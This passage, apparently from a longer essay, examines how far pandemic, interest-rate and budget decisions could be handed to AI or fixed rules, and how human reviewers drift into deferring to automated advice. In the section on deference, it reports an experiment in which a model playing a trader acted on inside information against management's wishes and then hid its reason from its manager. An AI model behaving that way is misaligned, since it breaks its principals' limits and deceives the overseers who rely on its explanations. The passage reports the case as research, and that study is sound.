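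Stanford dropped the formula within days and asked department heads to name the people at highest risk. By Monday night, more than 600 residents and fellows had been vaccinated. The new method was cruder and probably less consistent, since department heads might define risk differently. But the staff accepted it because it aimed to put the people at highest risk first, which was what they cared about, and because they could dispute decisions with a person.

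### Which pandemic decisions a machine could take

Eva had one aim, to find as many infected travellers as possible, and almost everyone shared it. Stanford's formula had at least two aims, and the people it ranked were competing with one another. Both systems rationed something scarce, but this difference matters more. It suggests that health agencies could fairly soon let AI decide where to send tests or which hospital's stocks to top up overnight. A mistake would show up within days, and the agency could correct it with the next delivery. *Reinforcement learning for healthcare operations management*, a review of the research, notes that such systems can respond very quickly once they are well trained. Choosing which patients go without a ventilator is also a supply decision, but a mistake can't be corrected and people disagree about the principle to follow.

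An AI system deciding on lockdowns or school closures would have few of Eva's advantages. Eva received thousands of test results on a busy day, while England had only three national lockdowns in the whole pandemic. Each came with a different variant, season or level of immunity, so a system could learn very little from one about the next.

Forecasts can also change the course of an epidemic, unlike that of a storm. Suppose a model predicts 40,000 hospital admissions, the news frightens people into staying at home, and only 10,000 admissions follow. The model looks badly wrong, although its warning may have prevented the other 30,000. If an agency then trains the model to match what happened, the model may underestimate the next wave. A reassuring forecast can turn out too low because it encourages people to go out. Testing in Greece, by contrast, had little effect on how many people were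 infected in other countries, so Eva's estimates stayed useful after it acted on them.

Kao, Chu and colleagues (2024), in *A dynamic approach to support outbreak management using reinforcement learning*, trained a system on a simulation of four Japanese regions to balance disease control against economic activity. The designers of any such system must decide how much economic loss to accept to prevent a death. If a month of closures would cost £5 billion and prevent 2,000 deaths, the system will order them only if its designers value preventing a death at more than £2.5 million. They would also have to put a monetary value on a child's missed month of school, and on keeping people from visiting a dying parent. These losses fall on different people from those the closures protect, so people would still dispute the threshold for action even if everyone trusted the forecast.

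The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that ministers failed to consider the consequences of school closures properly, according to Briefly's *Lockdown could have been avoided*. At a hearing, counsel speaking about children's interests said the education secretary seemed to have been largely excluded from the key decisions. If ministers had used a system that put an explicit value on lost schooling, the subject would at least have come up. That is a good reason to spell out a model's assumptions, but a weaker reason to let it decide whether to close schools.

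Germany is the best example of a government handing lockdown decisions to an automatic rule. In March 2021, its federal and state leaders agreed to tighten restrictions wherever weekly infections passed 100 per 100,000 people, but several states didn't follow through. In April, parliament turned the agreement into a law known as the emergency brake. If a district stayed above 100 for three days in a row, it automatically came under restrictions that included a night-time curfew. Above 165, schools had to stop teaching in person.

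This was delegation to a rule, and human failure was a large part of the reason, since the states had failed to act on a number they had already accepted. The rule used no forecast or AI. Politicians also kept control of the disputed part, bargaining over the threshold for schools, which an earlier draft had put at 200. The law expired at the end of June. An AI could make such a rule more accurate, perhaps by predicting hospital admissions instead of counting infections, but voters would find it harder to check why their schools had closed.

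### Advice that is hard to refuse

A government could keep all its formal powers over lockdowns and still let an AI decide in practice. *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025) explains that SAGE gives advice and does not make policy, yet in 2020 British ministers repeatedly told the public they were following the science. A minister who accepts a recommendation can point to the experts, but one who rejects it and then sees deaths rise will have to explain that decision to an inquiry. Rejecting an AI's recommendation would be even riskier for the minister if the AI had a better track record than the experts and kept a dated log of its recommendations.

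Ministers' behaviour in 2020 gives some reason to doubt this. England eased restrictions in July against advice, and Northern Ireland's ministers chose a four-week "circuit breaker" when their advisers wanted six. Fear of blame evidently gave ministers reasons to reject advice as well as to follow it, because voters and businesses would also blame them for closing too much. Ministers will find advice hardest to refuse early in a crisis, before anyone has organised against it, and when they lack the expertise to question it.

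SAGE needed more than 350 scientists and 105 meetings between January 2020 and February 2022, according to Hallett. An AI adviser could produce a new set of options every hour, far faster than a cabinet could examine them. The Inquiry also found that SAGE's advice suffered because the government never clearly stated its objectives. Scientists can ask ministers to clarify their objectives before giving advice, but a language model given the same vague request will usually produce a recommendation anyway, and that recommendation will include a choice about schools, jobs and deaths that ministers never made.

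## Interest rates, budgets and economic planning

Most central banks have a clearly stated objective, which Britain's scientists lacked in 2020. The European Central Bank (ECB), the Bank of England and the Federal Reserve (the Fed) all aim for 2% inflation, and the Fed also has to support employment. Central banks have decades of data, and their main decision is a single number, the interest rate. Economists proposed setting monetary policy by formula long before AI could have made such decisions, and one of their main reasons was human error.

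### Friedman's fixed rule

The American economist Milton Friedman blamed the Fed for much of the Great Depression. In *A Monetary History of the United States* (1963), he and Anna Schwartz argued that the Fed could have prevented the money supply from falling by about a third between 1929 and 1933. Friedman wanted a rule that would make the money supply grow by the same percentage every year, between 3% and 5%, regardless of economic conditions. In later interviews, he said he would like to replace the Fed with a computer.

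His argument didn't require officials to be incompetent. A change in policy takes many months to affect spending and prices, and the delay varies, so a stimulus meant for a slump may arrive during a boom. Friedman expressed the problem mathematically in 1953. Let *x* be the size of the economy's swings without any policy, *y* the size of the swings that policy adds, and *r* the correlation between the two. (Size here means the standard deviation.) The combined swings have a variance of

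*x*² + *y*² + 2*rxy*

This is smaller than *x*², the variance without any policy, only if *r* is below −*y* ÷ 2*x*. If policy has effects as large as the swings it is meant to offset, the correlation must be below −0.5, so an official who pushes in the right direction only slightly more often than not will make the economy less stable. If the effects are a fifth as large, a correlation below −0.1 is enough. Officials who are unsure of their timing should therefore do less.

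A fixed rule can also fail, because it assumes that people spend each dollar about as often one year as the next. If the money supply grows by 4% but each dollar changes hands 5% less often, total spending falls by about 1%. Something like this happened in the early 1980s, when Americans began to hold more money relative to their spending, partly because banks offered new kinds of account. The Fed had been targeting the money supply since 1979 but largely stopped in 1982.

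### Why a free hand can be a disadvantage

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, gave a reason for rules that doesn't involve error. In one of their examples, the best outcome is that nobody builds on a flood plain. But once people have built houses there, the government's best choice is to protect them with dams and levees. Builders know this, so they build. A government that always makes the best choice available therefore pays for levees that a ban on building would have made unnecessary.

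Inflation can work the same way. Suppose each percentage point of inflation above what people expected brings 4 units of benefit, because firms hire more when prices rise faster than wages, and that inflation does harm equal to half the square of its rate. If everyone expects prices to stay flat, 4% inflation brings 16 units of benefit and 8 of harm, so a well-meaning official chooses it. People then learn to expect 4%, and the same inflation does 8 units of harm with no benefit. Returning to zero would be worse, because inflation 4 points below what people expected would do 16 units of harm. If a law had fixed inflation at zero from the start, the country would have avoided all of this harm.

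The official in this example knows everything and wants the best for the public, so an AI that picked the best policy afresh each month would get the same bad result, however capable it was. A binding commitment helps, and governments have mostly sought one by changing who makes the decision. New Zealand gave its central bank independence and an inflation target in 1989, and many countries followed, handing the decision from politicians to officials who don't have to win elections.

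### The Taylor rule

In 1993, the economist John Taylor published a formula for the interest rate that responds to the state of the economy:

rate = inflation + 0.5 × output gap + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 2

The output gap is the percentage by which the economy's output exceeds its potential, roughly the most it can sustain without pushing up inflation. The 2 in brackets is the inflation target. The 2 at the end is Taylor's assumption about the neutral rate, the interest rate after inflation that neither stimulates the economy nor slows it. If inflation is 5% and output is 1% above potential, then

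rate = 5 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (5 − 2) + 2 = 9%

Inflation appears twice in the formula, so each extra percentage point of inflation raises the interest rate by 1.5 points. If the rate rose by less than one point, borrowing would become cheaper after inflation, just when the central bank wanted to discourage it.

Taylor's formula closely matched what the Fed had done between 1987 and 1992, with exceptions such as its response to the stock-market crash of October 1987. Taylor expected officials to use the formula alongside their own judgement rather than follow it mechanically.

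Anyone can work out Taylor's rule on paper, so a lack of computing power has never prevented a central bank from adopting it. The difficulty is in the inputs, because nobody can observe potential output, and statistical agencies revise their figures for actual output for years. In *Monetary Policy Rules Based on Real-Time Data*, Orphanides (2001) recalculated the rule with the figures officials had at the time, and often got considerably different interest rates than the revised figures gave.

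Suppose output is 1% above potential, as in the example, but the central bank's staff believe it is 3% below. The table shows how this error changes the interest rate under Taylor's rule and under a common variant that gives the output gap twice as much weight.

| Output gap used | Taylor's 1993 rule | Variant with double weight on output |
|---|---|---|
| 1% above potential (correct) | 9% | 9.5% |
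| 3% below potential (mistaken) | 7% | 5.5% |

The variant responds more strongly to slumps, including those that appear only because of errors in the data. Orphanides later argued that American officials made this kind of mistake in the 1970s, when they thought the economy was much further below its potential than later estimates suggest. He also argued that following Taylor's rule with the data available at the time would not have prevented that decade's inflation.

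AI is now making the output gap harder to estimate. In July 2026, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, warned that spending on data centres and chips can make an economy look overheated even if some of that spending expands what the economy can produce, according to CNA's *BIS says AI boom risks clouding central banks' inflation signals*. If this spending raises output by 2%, and one economist thinks potential output has risen by the same amount while another thinks it hasn't risen at all, Taylor's formula gives them interest rates one percentage point apart.

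The neutral rate is also uncertain. In his speech *AI and monetary policy*, Lane (2026), a member of the ECB's Executive Board, explains that optimism about AI could raise the rate by encouraging investment, while households that fear for their jobs could lower it by saving more. He considers the net effect uncertain and favours setting policy according to incoming data. Changing the final 2 in Taylor's formula to 1 or 3 would lower or raise the interest rate by a whole point.

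### What already happens without a decision

Governments automated a large part of economic policy decades ago, mostly through taxes and benefits. If a worker who earns $5,000 a month and pays $1,000 of it in tax loses her job, her tax falls to zero and she receives $2,000 in unemployment benefit. Her income after tax and benefits falls from $4,000 to $2,000, so the government has absorbed $3,000, or 60%, of her $5,000 loss in earnings. This happens without any minister having to notice that a recession has begun.

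Economists call such arrangements automatic stabilisers. Progressive taxes, which take a larger share of higher incomes, add to the effect because the share falls when incomes do. Dolls, Fuest and Peichl (2012) estimated that taxes and benefits would absorb 47% of the income lost to a rise in unemployment in the European Union and 34% in the United States. These rules require no forecasts, and they work well because each depends on an easily verified fact about one person, such as a lost job.

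A rule for the whole economy is harder to write. In 2019, the economist Claudia Sahm proposed sending money to American households automatically whenever the three-month average unemployment rate rose at least half a percentage point above its low of the previous year. That signal had appeared early in every American recession since the 1970s. It appeared again in the summer of 2024, but no recession followed. Unemployment had risen partly because immigration had increased the number of people looking for work. Sahm had suggested payments of about 0.7% of national income, so following the rule in 2024 would have cost roughly $200 billion.

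A few governments also manage their currency by a fixed rule. Hong Kong's monetary authority must buy or sell Hong Kong dollars when the exchange rate reaches either edge of a narrow band around 7.8 to the US dollar, so local interest rates largely follow American ones. Argentina adopted a stricter rule in 1991, after prices had risen more than thirtyfold in 1989. A law fixed the peso at one US dollar and required the central bank to back its pesos with reserves. Argentina's law is probably the clearest case in economic policy of human failure driving delegation. Inflation fell to single figures within a few years. But when Brazil, a major trading partner, let its currency fall in 1999, Argentina couldn't respond. It abandoned the rule in January 2002, after years of recession and a run on the banks.

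### Automatic budgets

Legislatures have tried to restrain their own spending in a similar way. In 1985, the US Congress passed the Gramm–Rudman–Hollings Act, which set a deficit limit that fell each year and ordered automatic spending cuts if the forecast deficit was too high. The Comptroller General, whom Congress can remove, would calculate the cuts. Even though the law contained a formula for them, the Supreme Court struck down this arrangement in 1986 because carrying out the law was a job for the executive branch, and Congress could not give it to an official it controlled. Congress relaxed the limits in 1987 and replaced the system in 1990.

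Britain dealt with a different weakness, the suspicion that finance ministers chose optimistic forecasts to make their budgets look affordable. Since 2010, the independent Office for Budget Responsibility has produced the official forecasts, while ministers still decide on taxes and spending. In September 2022, Liz Truss's government announced about £45 billion of tax cuts without publishing a forecast from the office. Government bond prices fell sharply, and within weeks she had dropped most of the cuts and resigned. The missing forecast was only one cause, but few finance ministers will want to announce major tax cuts without one again.

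Both reforms addressed self-interest. A better forecasting model would not have done so, because a minister who controls the model can choose its assumptions.

### Project Cybersyn

The most famous attempt to manage an economy with a computer took place in Chile. In 1971, Salvador Allende's government was nationalising companies faster than it could learn to run them, and one of its officials, Fernando Flores, asked the British management consultant Stafford Beer for help. Eden Medina tells the story in *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011).

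Beer's team built a network of telex machines that let state companies send messages and production figures to Santiago. The team also wrote software, run on one of the government's few mainframe computers, that checked some of those figures for unusual changes. The software was at the advisory level: it would first warn a factory's own managers, and alert officials above them only if the problem persisted. The figures often arrived too late to be much use.

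The rest of the plan was mostly unrealized. A simulator of the whole economy never got beyond experiments. A prototype control room was built, but nobody ran the economy from it, and assistants had to prepare the slides for its screens by hand. Beer also imagined a dial in every home that citizens could use to show how happy they were with the government.

The telex network was the most useful part of the project. When truck owners went on strike in October 1972, officials used it to find out where goods were short and to direct the trucks that were still running. The network let people share information quickly, but people still decided what to do with it. The military coup of September 1973 ended the project before it had a fair test.

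### The inflation forecasts of 2021 and 2022

At the end of 2021, all three central banks in the table badly underestimated inflation. Anyone who wants AI to take over monetary policy can now point to this obvious human failure.

| Central bank | What it expected in late 2021 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | Prices would rise 2.6% during 2022 | They rose almost 6% |
| ECB | Inflation would average 3.2% in 2022 | It averaged 8.4% |
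| Bank of England | Inflation would peak at about 5% in April 2022 | It peaked at 11.1% in October 2022 |

The Fed kept its interest rate near zero until March 2022, when American consumer prices were almost 8% higher than a year earlier. It waited that long partly because it had promised in September 2020 not to raise the rate until employment had recovered and inflation had reached 2% and was on track to go moderately higher. Officials made that promise to persuade markets that borrowing would stay cheap, and it made them slower to respond when conditions changed.

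Some of the error was unavoidable with the information available. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 raised European gas prices sharply, and ECB staff later attributed most of their forecast errors to energy prices. Bernanke and Blanchard (2023) found that shortages and food and energy prices explained most of the early rise in American inflation, and that the tight labour market became important later.

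The economist Larry Summers was among those who warned of inflation. In February 2021, he pointed out that President Biden's proposed stimulus would add about $150 billion a month to an economy producing only about $50 billion a month less than it could. This comparison required only simple arithmetic and the official estimate of the output gap. He was right that inflation would rise, though Bernanke and Blanchard's results suggest that too much spending explains less of the early rise than he had feared.

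Taylor's formula would also have raised interest rates sooner. In mid-2021, American prices were up about 4% over the year on the Fed's preferred measure. If output was 1% below potential, the formula gives a rate of 6.5%. With the same output gap, it also gives 6.5% for mid-2008, when oil was very expensive and prices had again risen about 4% over the year. The Fed's rate was then 2%, and the banking system came close to collapse within months, so a rate of 6.5% would have been a disaster. Taylor's original version used a broader price index that had risen only about 2% by mid-2008, which lowers the result to 3.5%. So even with a fixed formula, somebody has to choose a measure of inflation, and the right choice may not be clear until afterwards.

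### Would machine learning have seen it coming?

Machine learning can forecast inflation well in ordinary times. Medeiros and colleagues (2021) tested many methods on American data up to 2015 and got the best results from random forests, which combine hundreds of decision trees. Each tree sorts past months by a series of questions, such as whether wages were growing faster than 3%, and then predicts the average inflation that followed the months that resemble the present one.

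A random forest averages past outcomes, so one trained directly on inflation rates can't predict a rate higher than any in its training data. Euro area inflation had never gone above 4.1% before 2021, and it reached 10.6% in October 2022. A forest might have shown in late 2021 that the official forecast was too low, which would have been valuable, but it could not have predicted a rate of 10%.

Other methods can extrapolate beyond their past data. Goulet Coulombe (2022) built a neural network whose forecasts captured the 2021 rise in American inflation well, but he published it after the rise had begun. When many research teams try many models, some will fit any past episode by luck. If 50 teams each had a 5% chance of matching 2021 by luck, the chance that at least one did would be 92% (1 − 0.95^50). A central bank needed to know in advance which model to trust, but in early 2021 the record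 of the previous thirty years favoured models that predicted low inflation.

### The ECB's forest

At the end of 2022, when inflation was near its peak, the ECB added a machine-learning model to the tools it uses to prepare decisions. The model uses 60 variables covering inflation expectations, cost pressures, economic activity and financial conditions (Arce, Klieber and colleagues, 2026, *Navigating uncertain times with the help of artificial intelligence*). Most standard models use only a handful.

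The model is a quantile regression forest, which groups similar past periods as a random forest does but keeps the full spread of their outcomes instead of only the average. Suppose 100 past quarters resemble the present one, and core inflation, which excludes food and energy, was below 2.2% in 16 of them and above 2.8% in another 16. The model then gives a range of 2.2% to 2.8%, which should contain the true figure about two thirds of the time. Staff compare that range with the official projection. If the projection is 2.2%, at the bottom of the range, inflation is more likely to come in above it than below it.

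The model gave this kind of warning twice in 2025, for the second and fourth quarters. Each time, its range was mostly or entirely above the official projection, and core inflation came in 0.2 percentage points higher than projected. The projection was more accurate when it was near the middle of the range. Arce and colleagues also used the model to work out why forecasts were changing, and found that wages and the prices firms expected to charge mattered most in 2025.

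This is a useful but modest achievement. The evidence covers only four quarters, and two of the people describing the model helped to develop it. Staff also update the model several times a quarter, while the ECB publishes official projections only once a quarter, so the later versions had newer data. An error of 0.2 points is tiny compared with the error of more than five points for 2022. In Taylor's formula, a 0.2-point error would change the interest rate by 0.3 points, about one ordinary rate rise. It would matter less in practice because the ECB looks at where inflation is heading over the next few years, not at a single quarter.

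The staff use the model to help produce the short-term forecast and describe the risks around it, but only the members of the Governing Council set interest rates.

### Simulated rate-setters

Researchers have also used language models to simulate policymakers. In *FOMC In Silico*, Kazinnik and Sinclair (2025) built an AI agent for each member of the Fed's rate-setting committee and had the agents debate and vote in a simulation of the July 2025 meeting. The agents ended up close to the interest rate that the real committee kept. They disagreed more when the researchers added political pressure to the scenario.

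Simulations like this may help economists study how committees behave, but matching the real committee is a poor test of whether an AI would set interest rates well. An AI that perfectly imitated the Fed in 2021 would have kept the rate near zero for just as long as the Fed did.

Another problem with comparing a model's answers with what happened to the economy is that its training text may include the outcome. Faria-e-Castro and Leibovici (2024) asked Google's PaLM model to forecast American inflation for dates between 2019 and 2023, using only what was known at each date. Its errors were smaller overall than those of a well-known survey of professional forecasters. But PaLM had been trained on text written after many of those dates, including news reports of the inflation it was asked to forecast. This is a worse problem than the revised hospital figures that made Google's Covid forecasts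 look more accurate, because those figures revealed only part of the outcome.

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, found that language models could recall many past economic figures exactly, and that telling them to ignore anything after a certain date didn't reliably stop them from using it. He et al. (2025) instead trained models only on text from before a given date. These models are a fairer test, but they learn from much less text than the leading commercial ones.

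A central bank could instead test a model live, but that would be very slow. If a change in interest rates takes about 18 months to have most of its effect on inflation, a model advising on the Fed's eight meetings a year would have made 12 recommendations before anyone could judge the first. By then, its developer would probably have replaced it with a newer model that had no track record.

### How central banks use AI now

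Central banks are keen users of AI, but mostly for tasks other than setting interest rates. *AI readiness in central banks* (Cova, 2026), a BIS report published in October, describes significant interest in AI across a wide range of their activities. *Governance and implementation of artificial intelligence in central banks* (Araujo, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) reports on an earlier survey of 60 jurisdictions, conducted between September and November 2024 by the Irving Fisher Committee, a group of central-bank statisticians hosted by the BIS. In that survey, 88% were already using generative AI, mainly to write text and computer code.

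Central banks expected AI to have its greatest impact on cyber security, research and statistics, and a milder but still promising effect on monetary policy and their other core duties. Their use of AI in research and statistics sometimes exceeded expectations, but their cyber security projects fell short of them, perhaps because the banks were short of computing resources and specialist staff.

*IFC survey on central banks' use of AI and ML*, a presentation by the committee's chair (Naudon, 2025), shows that the committee asked about AI's impact within two years. A bank that expected AI to transform its inflation forecasts could therefore answer "high" for monetary policy without intending to let AI set an interest rate. One of the committee's charts also compares fields by an average score that counts "not sure" as 1 and "not impactful at all" as 2, so a bank that was unsure lowered the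 average more than one that expected no impact.

Economics departments at central banks now rate the impact of AI on their work at three out of five on average, nearly 50% higher than in 2023 and 2024, according to Central Banking's *Economics Benchmarks 2026 report* (2026). Araujo, Bruno and colleagues give examples of its use in *Generative artificial intelligence in central banking*. Denmark's central bank uses language models to read job advertisements and track which skills employers want, and the central bank of the Philippines has improved its inflation forecasts with indicators drawn from domestic news. The researchers add that traditional statistics are sometimes the better choice, given the costs and risks of newer methods, and that AI agents need careful human oversight.

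Financial authorities lag behind the firms they supervise in adopting AI. In a survey of 130 central banks and other authorities published in April 2026, only two in ten reported advanced use of AI, less than half the rate among financial firms, according to Global News' *Regulators lag banks in AI as Anthropic’s Mythos raises oversight concerns* (2026).

Worries about security explain only part of central banks' caution about using AI in monetary policy. SEACEN Centre's *The Adoption of AI in SEACEN Member Central Banks* reports that 95% of the Asian central banks it surveyed named information security as a key risk, 84% named dependence on outside suppliers and 79% named models whose workings they can't see. (These percentages would fit a sample of only 19 institutions.) But central banks expect less from AI in monetary policy than in cyber security, where they expect the most from it,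 even though a leak or an unreliable supplier could do great harm there too.

### Slow feedback and few crises

The lack of feedback explains more, because rate-setters get much less of it than security teams do. The Fed has made roughly 260 scheduled rate decisions since Taylor published his rule in 1993, but the United States has had only three recessions in that time. They followed a collapse in technology shares, a banking crisis and a pandemic, so a system that learned from the first two would have been poorly prepared for the third. The effects of rate decisions also overlap. If inflation falls in 2024, nobody can say with confidence how much of the fall came from the June 2022 rate rise, how much came from the July rise, and how much would have happened anyway.

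Researchers can give an AI more experience by simulating an economy. Hinterlang and Tänzer (2021), for example, used reinforcement learning to train an AI on a model of the American economy. In that model, the policies it learned did better than common interest-rate rules, including the Taylor rule, but a real economy might respond differently.

### Markets that adapt to the rule

The economist Robert Lucas explained in 1976 why such a simulation can mislead. A model fitted to past data describes how people behaved under past policies. If the policy changes, people change their behaviour and the model becomes inaccurate.

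Sometimes a rule works better because people react to it. American mortgage rates rose from 3.1% at the end of 2021 to almost 3.9% the week before the Fed's first increase in March 2022, because lenders expected increases. Part of the policy therefore took effect before the Fed voted on it. An AI whose decisions markets could predict would also have this advantage, but would lose some of it whenever a developer updated the model, since traders would have to guess how the new version would react.

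People can also learn to manipulate what a machine reads. Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found that American companies whose reports attract many automated readers tend to avoid words that the software counts as negative. If a central bank let an AI set interest rates partly by reading company reports and news, banks and property developers that wanted lower rates would have a strong reason to sound gloomy. The AI might interpret a survey correctly today but get it wrong next year, once respondents knew their answers could affect interest rates.

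Speculators can attack a rule if they think a government will eventually break it. Britain had clearly promised to keep the pound above a fixed value against the German mark, so traders knew exactly what to bet against. In September 1992, they sold so many pounds that the government gave up the promise within a day, even after announcing that it would raise interest rates from 10% to 15%.

### Who answers for unemployment

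The other obstacle to delegation is that monetary policy hurts some people to help others. When Paul Volcker's Fed raised interest rates to nearly 20% to end the inflation of the 1970s, unemployment reached 10.8%. Home builders mailed him pieces of lumber in protest, and farmers drove their tractors to the Fed's headquarters. He repeatedly had to defend the policy before Congress.

A formula for setting interest rates contains a judgement about how to weigh inflation against jobs. Suppose a central bank can bring inflation down from 4% to 2% in one year with the loss of 600,000 jobs, or in three years with the loss of 200,000. Its data can improve those estimates, but can't establish whether saving 400,000 jobs justifies two more years of high inflation. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argues in *Unelected Power* (2018) that elected politicians should make such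 choices about values and give independent officials a clear objective. A 2% target settles only part of the question, because it doesn't specify how quickly to reach it.

Officials say they intend to keep making the decision themselves. NDTV reports that in a working group of ten central banks, more than 60% of respondents said AI tools did not yet support their core operations. The banks that had gone furthest with AI were the most cautious about its risks. "AI helps us see more, but decisions must remain with people," one participant said. Central bankers have an interest in saying so, since handing over decisions would mean giving up their own power, but they took much the same position on simple formulas. In 2015, the US House of Representatives passed a bill that would have made the Fed publish a policy rule and explain how it differed from the Taylor rule. Janet Yellen, then the Fed's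 chair, strongly opposed the bill, and it died in the Senate. The Fed now regularly publishes what several such rules would recommend, but its committee remains free to ignore them.

### The case for delegating anyway

Political pressure, more than poor forecasting, is the best argument for taking interest rate decisions away from people. White House tapes show that Richard Nixon pressed the Fed's chair, Arthur Burns, to keep interest rates low before the 1972 election. In March 2021, Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, dismissed the governor of the central bank two days after a large rate rise. Almost any sensible formula would have done better than the bank, which later cut rates while inflation was climbing. By October 2022, inflation was above 85%.

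A president who can dismiss a central bank governor can probably also replace a computer program that sets interest rates, or order its operators to change the inflation target. The program's independence would depend on the law protecting it, and a country with strong enough laws to protect a program could use them to protect a governor.

A milder proposal would set the interest rate automatically by a published formula unless the committee voted for a different rate and explained why, which is delegation at the veto level. Under this arrangement, the committee could still have rejected a rate of 6.5% in 2008, and would have had to justify staying near zero in 2021. But it might also reject the formula's rate when it shouldn't, and if it overruled the formula at most meetings, the default would soon have little effect.

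Financial supervision faces more pressure to delegate decisions to AI than rate-setting does, because a supervisor watching for fraud or a bank run may have only hours to act, while a rate-setting committee usually has six weeks between meetings. The April 2026 survey argues that to keep up with the systems they supervise, regulators must adopt AI agents that can act without human oversight, Global News reports.

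Staff may hand much of the interest rate decision to AI without anyone proposing it. Committee members generally start from a forecast their staff prepared, and Arce and colleagues expect machine learning to play a growing role in forecasting and in informing decisions. If a model raises the inflation forecast by one percentage point and the members respond in line with Taylor's formula, they will raise interest rates by 1.5 points, even though each member votes freely.

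## When people keep the final say but stop using it

Like rate-setting committees, security analysts, dispatchers and flood officials can gradually come to follow a model without ever deciding to, even if they are conscientious.

### How advice becomes deference

Lack of time is a major reason people stop using their final say. An official with 40 recommendations to approve in an hour has 90 seconds for each. If a proper check takes ten minutes, she can check only six and has to judge the other 34 by some quicker test, usually whether the system has been right before.

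A good record then makes checking look like a waste. If the system is wrong once in 200 recommendations and each check takes ten minutes, the official will work for about 33 hours to find one error, and her manager may ask whether that is worth her salary. She may also get worse at finding errors, because people often overlook things they rarely see. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to search cluttered pictures for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Making a system more accurate may therefore make its reviewers less likely to catch the errors that remain.

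Some recommendations are hard to check even when there is time. The official can compare a flood forecast with the river, but advice on which of thirty districts to clear first depends on too many things for her to verify in one night. A language model will usually supply plausible reasons, but they come from the system she is checking. ECO reports that Lagarde described an experiment in which a model, playing a trader at an invented investment firm, traded on inside information although it had been told that management disapproved. The model then hid its reason from its manager, so a manager who read only its explanation would have found nothing wrong.

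Officials also have to think about blame, like the ministers who said they were following the science. Suppose an official would get nine times as much blame for overruling a machine that was right as for following one that was wrong. By the same arithmetic as the action threshold, she protects herself by overruling the machine only when she is more than 90% sure it is wrong. If she is 80% sure, she will sign an order she thinks is probably a mistake.

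People also accept AI more readily as an adviser than as something that acts for them. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) gave 121 people in Britain and the United States eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to leave a stable job for an art residency. Three AI advisers responded to each dilemma using the participant's values, as measured by a questionnaire. The first recommended the option those values favoured and gave those values as its reasons. The second recommended the same option for other reasons, and the third appealed to the participant's values but recommended the opposite option.

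Participants chose the third adviser most often, in 40% of cases, when asked whom they would consult. When they then considered new tasks, they rejected all three advisers in 12% of choices if the adviser would be consulted, and in 38% if it would act on their behalf. These were hypothetical choices about private life, so they are weak evidence of how a ministry would choose. But institutions seem to share this preference for advice over delegation, since emergency managers who wouldn't let a machine order an evacuation were happy to ask one for predictions. The popularity of the third adviser also suggests that people will consider conclusions they wouldn't have reached themselves if the reasons appeal to their values.

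### Experiments with wrong advice

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) measured automation bias by testing what students did when a computer aid was wrong. The students had to watch several gauges in a simulated flying task, and some of them had an aid that usually alerted them when a gauge needed attention. When the aid failed to alert them, students who had it responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without one. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it and they knew the gauges were reliable.

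Three researchers at Ohio State University, Morey, Rayo and Woods, found a similar problem with a hospital tool, which AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) summarises. They asked 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses to review ten past cases from intensive care and rate their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. The participants worked in four ways:

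- without AI;
- with an AI estimate of the chance that the patient would need emergency attention;
- with AI notes that highlighted relevant vital signs;
- with both the estimate and the notes.

With the AI's best estimates, participants were 53% to 67% better at telling emergencies from other cases than without AI. With its most misleading estimates, they were 96% to 120% worse. A fall of 100% on this measure would mean that they were no more worried about the emergencies than about the other patients, and a larger fall would mean that they were more worried about the other patients. Nurses without AI had easily handled some of the cases where the AI was misleading. Adding the notes to the estimate made no significant difference. Participants didn't reliably recognise when the AI was wrong, and the researchers don't think lack of effort explains this.

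These figures describe the tool at its best and worst, so they don't show whether it does more good than harm. If a good estimate improved judgement by 60% and a misleading one worsened it by 108%, the tool would have to give good estimates in more than 64% of cases to break even. Hospitals might see very few estimates as bad as the study's worst. Nearly all the participants were students. The researchers are building software for the testing method they recommend. They also report serious weaknesses whenever they tested AI tools in other safety-critical fields, but their summary gives no figures for those tests.

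Experience may offer some protection, although the Ohio State team says it doesn't reliably predict who recovers from the AI's mistakes. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced group rated about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced group also did much worse with wrong suggestions, rating 45% of the scans correctly compared with 82% when the suggestion was right.

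Staff at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better with a risk score that helped them decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. A technical fault made some of the scores wrong, and De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow those scores than the correct ones, even though they didn't know about the fault. They did this work every day and had other information, including the call itself. The dispatchers in Copenhagen went further and ignored most of their alerts, so people don't always defer to these systems.

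### What an override rate leaves out

How often an agency's staff overrule a system is, on its own, a nearly useless measure of whether they still think for themselves, because it depends on the system's accuracy as well as on their attention. The table shows two hypothetical officials who each review 1,000 recommendations and never overrule a correct one.

| | Attentive official, good system | Inattentive official, poor system |
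|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 10 | 100 |
| Share the official catches | 100% | 10% |
| Times the official overrules the system | 10 | 10 |
| Errors that get through | 0 | 90 |

Both officials overrule the system 1% of the time. Their agency could tell them apart by planting wrong recommendations. Airports already test baggage screeners this way, with software that inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray of an ordinary bag. If the agency planted 50 wrong recommendations, the first official would catch all or nearly all of them and the second about five.

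Planted errors show only whether staff notice the kinds of error somebody thought to plant. The agency also has to withdraw each one before anyone acts on it. Hawaii's false missile alert began as a surprise drill, so emergency agencies would be wiser to plant errors in a simulation than in live work.

Another test is to have officials record their own judgement before they see the system's. Suppose an official disagrees with the system in 100 cases, and it later proves right in 60 of them. If she switches to its answer 95% of the time whether it is right or wrong, she can't tell its good advice from its bad. Following the system is still better than ignoring it, but her review adds almost nothing. If she switches in 95% of the cases where it is right and only 40% of those where it is wrong, her review stops most of its wrong answers in these cases.

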